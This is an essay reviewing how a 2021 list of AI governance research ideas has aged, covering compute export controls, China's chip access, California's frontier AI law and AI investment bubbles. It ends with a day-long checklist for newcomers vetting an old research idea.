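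According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), some fellows extended earlier work while others moved into subjects entirely new to them. A fellow who is new to a subject could find a question on a published list during the first two weeks, but GovAI doesn't describe lists as part of the process.

People still offer newcomers ready-made projects, though these often come with a host organisation or project lead. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for work other than traditional research, such as organising events or managing policy engagement. GovAI or a partner organisation pitches each project, and the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that submitted projects for summer 2026. Future Impact's *AI Policy* describes a similar arrangement for research. Two of its project leads, Korinek and Anderljung, contributed to the 2021 list. Korinek is working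 on measuring economic growth. Anderljung is running a project on delays in releasing AI models and also offers a range of independent governance projects.

In these programmes, someone has already agreed to supervise the work or wants the result, whereas in 2021 GovAI said only that it might be able to help. The change fits Aird's conclusion that newcomers need mentors more than they need further questions. But GovAI has not said that it made the change because fewer people took up the listed ideas than it had hoped, and a fellowship can provide this support only to the people it admits.

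GovAI could learn more about uptake with little effort by asking every fellow where their question came from and checking a year later whether they had finished. To find out whether lists lead to more finished research, a programme could send a list to a random half of the applicants it turns down and later compare how many people in each half finished a project. This would require many applicants. With only 20 people in each half, a difference between four finishing with the list and two without it could easily be due to chance.

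## How the ideas have aged since 2021

A newcomer using the 2021 list has to find out which of its questions are still worth answering. Neel Nanda stopped recommending his own list when it was two years old, and Anderljung and Carlier's list is now five and a half years old.

### How an entry goes stale

The simplest way is for somebody to answer it, as Ding largely did with his own entry on military accidents.

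An idea can also become outdated once the decision it was meant to inform has been made. When Anderljung asked whether governments should set up compute funds, the United States had only a task force examining a national research cloud. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of that cloud in January 2024. Researchers can now study who received computing power and how they used it, which is easier than arguing about it in advance.

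Some research ideas rest on premises that no longer hold. Anderljung and Lintz listed OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits among the self-governance measures worth learning from, but OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Anyone who had planned to study how well the cap restrained OpenAI would now have to ask why it didn't last, which may be the better question.

The supporting material for an entry can also become unavailable. Part of Anderljung's evidence that compute is easy to govern came from an unpublished paper by Shahar Avin and a forthcoming one by Miles Brundage. Readers in 2021 could write and ask for these papers, but a reader who can't reach Avin or Brundage today has to make the argument without them.

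Most entries contain several questions, and some go out of date faster than others. Four entries on subjects that have changed a great deal since 2021 show how large the difference can be.

### Compute providers

Anderljung's entry on compute providers is about what chip makers and cloud companies should monitor or forbid. He pointed out that American export controls covered certain cutting-edge chips but not cloud access to them, so a company that couldn't buy a chip might still rent one. He suggested extending the controls to cloud computing. But he wasn't sure governments could control particular uses, and he worried that treating compute as a national security matter would make global cooperation harder.

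The gap stayed open for more than five years. Partly to close it, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to establish who their clients are, using "Know Your Customer" checks like those banks run. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Chinese AI firms were still legally renting Nvidia chips overseas. A US agency was mapping how they did it, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

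A US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

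The rule settles whether export controls can apply to cloud computing, at least in American law. But it works by controlling chips, and the owner of a foreign data centre would probably comply in large part because they want to buy more chips.

Customer checks are also part of the law now. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made them a condition of licences for some chips. The recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the licence applicant must list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

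Anderljung's question about how governments can tell whether providers comply has become more pressing. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Officials will need some way to tell whether operators have really separated it or have done so only on paper. Anderljung's questions about customers' privacy, and about whether strict rules drive users to more lenient providers, are still open.

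### China's access to chips

Anderljung thought the United States should use its control over cutting-edge chips sparingly, at least at first. He expected most of the benefit to come from mutual dependence between the United States and China and from being able to track how China used the chips. He also feared that American policymakers would find restraint very difficult and would force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry.

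He was right about the lack of restraint. Morrison Foerster says BIS has expanded the controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In November 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In 2024, it added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. That left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the requirement for foreign subsidiaries still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

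BIS has also loosened some controls. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed licence applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). But the November rule then added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS feared that chips would be diverted through those countries.

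Anderljung wondered whether the United States could credibly assure Chinese companies working on civilian applications that they wouldn't face controls. The United States has given no such general assurance. The remote-access rule depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of how it uses the chips.

Events have also partly answered his question about tension between the two countries. In *AI governance and strategy*, a 2024 list of research questions, Barnard and Robertson asked whether China could use its control of raw materials to bargain for looser American export controls. The following year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths in exchange for a one-year suspension of an American export-control rule on companies affiliated with blacklisted ones.

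The most useful question now is probably what effect the controls have had. China was already investing heavily in chips before 2022, so its chip industry's growth since then doesn't show that the controls caused it. The overseas rentals that Stanciuc described suggest that Chinese AI firms still wanted Nvidia's chips in 2026, but they don't show how much the controls had slowed those firms. Anderljung's questions about Taiwan and new chip designs also remain open.

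### The California Effect

The "California Effect" is the tendency of strict Californian rules, such as the state's car emission standards, to spread elsewhere. Anderljung's examples of early Californian AI policies included a privacy law, a law on disclosing bots and limits on facial recognition. None of these dealt with extreme risks, and he considered it crucial to know whether rules that did would also spread.

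California now regulates developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

New York followed in December 2025, though it is a less clear case of imitation. Its legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June, three months before Newsom signed California's. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. California therefore seems to have influenced the content of New York's law more than the decision to pass one. A stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 may also have influenced New York somewhat, so a researcher should look at failed bills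 as well as laws.

Anderljung expected rules to spread partly because companies often find it cheaper to make one product for every market. A duty to publish safety plans spreads almost automatically, since anyone in the world can read a plan that a company publishes for California. But more expensive duties, such as compulsory testing, might not spread in the same way.

His question about whether California has the capacity to enforce its rules is more pressing now that it has some. Another problem, which he didn't raise, is whether the federal government will let state rules stand. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

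### Bubbles

Anderljung's entry on bubbles has become more topical, and its main questions are still open. The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November and, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), thinks that the AI boom is supporting global growth but that the borrowing behind it leaves the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. The Bank estimated that large technology firms' AI-related bond issues would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings.

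Heavy borrowing doesn't prove there is a bubble, because the profits may arrive. It also doesn't show whether investors are relying on one another's beliefs, as they do in the bubbles Shiller described.

The Bank was also answering a different question, about financial stability, whereas Anderljung wanted to know whether booms and busts change the speed of research. He suggested in 2021 that a bust might do little harm to research, because talented researchers matter more than venture capital and don't change careers quickly. This argument looks weaker now that the leading companies depend on enormous purchases of chips and data centres, some made with borrowed money. If lending stopped, the researchers might stay but have much less computing power.

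A newcomer could work on part of this. Anderljung recommended looking at companies' financial statements, which now contain far more about AI. He warned that actual research would be hard to separate from spending that is only labeled as research, and that problem has probably grown.

### Why the historical entries last

Zaidi's entry on nuclear strategists has aged little since 2021 because it concerns their influence in the 1950s. His reading list is still a reasonable place to start. A historian may publish an answer first, but new policies such as export rules can't make the question obsolete. The same applies to the history of AI winters in Anderljung's entry on bubbles.

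Historical projects that rely on interviews gradually become harder to do. Garfinkel's project on nanotechnology depends on people who were active in the 1980s and 1990s, and fewer of them will be available each year. Daniel Ellsberg, whose memoir Zaidi recommended, died in 2023, but his death matters little for Zaidi's project.

Anderljung's proposed review of strategic-trade theory has aged because AI models can now find and summarise much of a literature in an afternoon, though the question itself isn't outdated. A plain summary is probably less useful to readers than it would have been in 2021, and weaker evidence of its author's ability. It may still be a good project to check the estimates, such as those of how much Airbus is worth to Europe, and explain why they differ.

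### How list-makers have responded

In 2024, Anderljung and Moritz von Knebel published a new list of 78 ideas, more than four times as many as in 2021. Their reasons were much the same as before. More people wanted to do this research, and many researchers had more ideas than time. A summary, *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, includes questions about the nationalisation of AI, whistleblowers, and tools for designing biological molecules. It also mentions compute thresholds as a trigger for regulation, which resembles Avin's suggestion in the 2021 list that regulation should increase with an actor's access to compute. None of the summary's eight headings is about history, so the new list may date faster than the old one.

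*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) covers the technical side of the field. Its authors, who include Anderljung, Garfinkel and Heim, revised it in April 2025, nine months after the first version. Revision is probably the best way to keep such a list current, but it takes continuing work from people with other commitments.

Some compilers leave out older ideas. One directory of AI safety projects includes almost nothing from before 2024. For the ENAIS list, Jaime and Teun used only posts from the previous 14 months, with one exception. A cut-off like this would exclude Zaidi's entry, which is still good. Recent ideas can also expire. One project on the ENAIS list was to prepare for the AI Safety Summit in Seoul, which took place in May 2024.

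Barnard and Robertson acknowledged that neither of them had held a research or implementation post in AI governance, and they told readers to take their questions on the European Union with a "big pinch of salt". To compensate, they relied heavily on other people's lists. They also treated President Biden's executive order on AI as current policy. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed part of the premise of their question about the Department of Homeland Security's role under it. The same thing could easily have happened to more experienced authors.

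*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups most of its roughly 400 questions by scenario, such as an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development or an American national project to build advanced AI first. This grouping makes some of the questions' premises easy to check. For example, how a national project would absorb private developers matters much less if the government looks unlikely to start one. But Barnett and Scher acknowledge that many of the questions are "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects", which is a drawback for beginners.

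Effective Thesis have tried to keep better track of the help available. Their prototype database, from August 2024, has a field for research support beside each question. With little effort, compilers could also give every entry a date and a named contact, which would save readers a lot of checking.

### A check that takes a day

Newcomers can do this checking themselves before committing months to an idea. For the compute providers entry, a day's work might go as follows.

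1. **Note the date.** The document is from 3 June 2021, 16 months before the first broad chip controls. Anything Anderljung wrote about current law needs checking.

2. **Search for later work that cites the entry's sources.** Anderljung relied on a 2021 paper about the chip supply chain by Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson, and academic search engines list the papers that cite it. Searching for "Know Your Customer" and "compute" should also turn up Egan and Heim's proposal. Another important find would be *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose many authors include Heim, Brundage and Anderljung. A general survey of what compute providers could do is no longer a promising project.

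3. **Look for new law.** Law firms often summarise new rules within days. Besides Morrison Foerster's guide there is Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The official announcement is worth reading too. In it, BIS (2026) said that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the best reader for a memo may not work at BIS.

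4. **Confirm the premise.** The claim that export controls leave out cloud computing is no longer true. The facts behind the other questions need checking as well. Anderljung expected strict rules to drive customers abroad, and his example was the social network Parler, which he said had moved to a Russian cloud company called SkySilk after Amazon dropped it. SkySilk is actually Californian. The case shows a customer moving to a more lenient company, which is weaker evidence that customers will leave the country.

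5. **Write to the author or to someone now working on the subject.** Anderljung is still supervising projects, and Heim knows the subject well. The email should be short and ask about one narrow question, such as how an official could verify that a data centre in Malaysia really keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold. It should also ask whether anyone is already working on this.

The reply may take longer than a day, but writing soon is worthwhile because BIS is accepting public comments on the rule only until 19 January 2027. Someone who started in early December 2026 would have about six weeks to send an answer to people who had asked for one.
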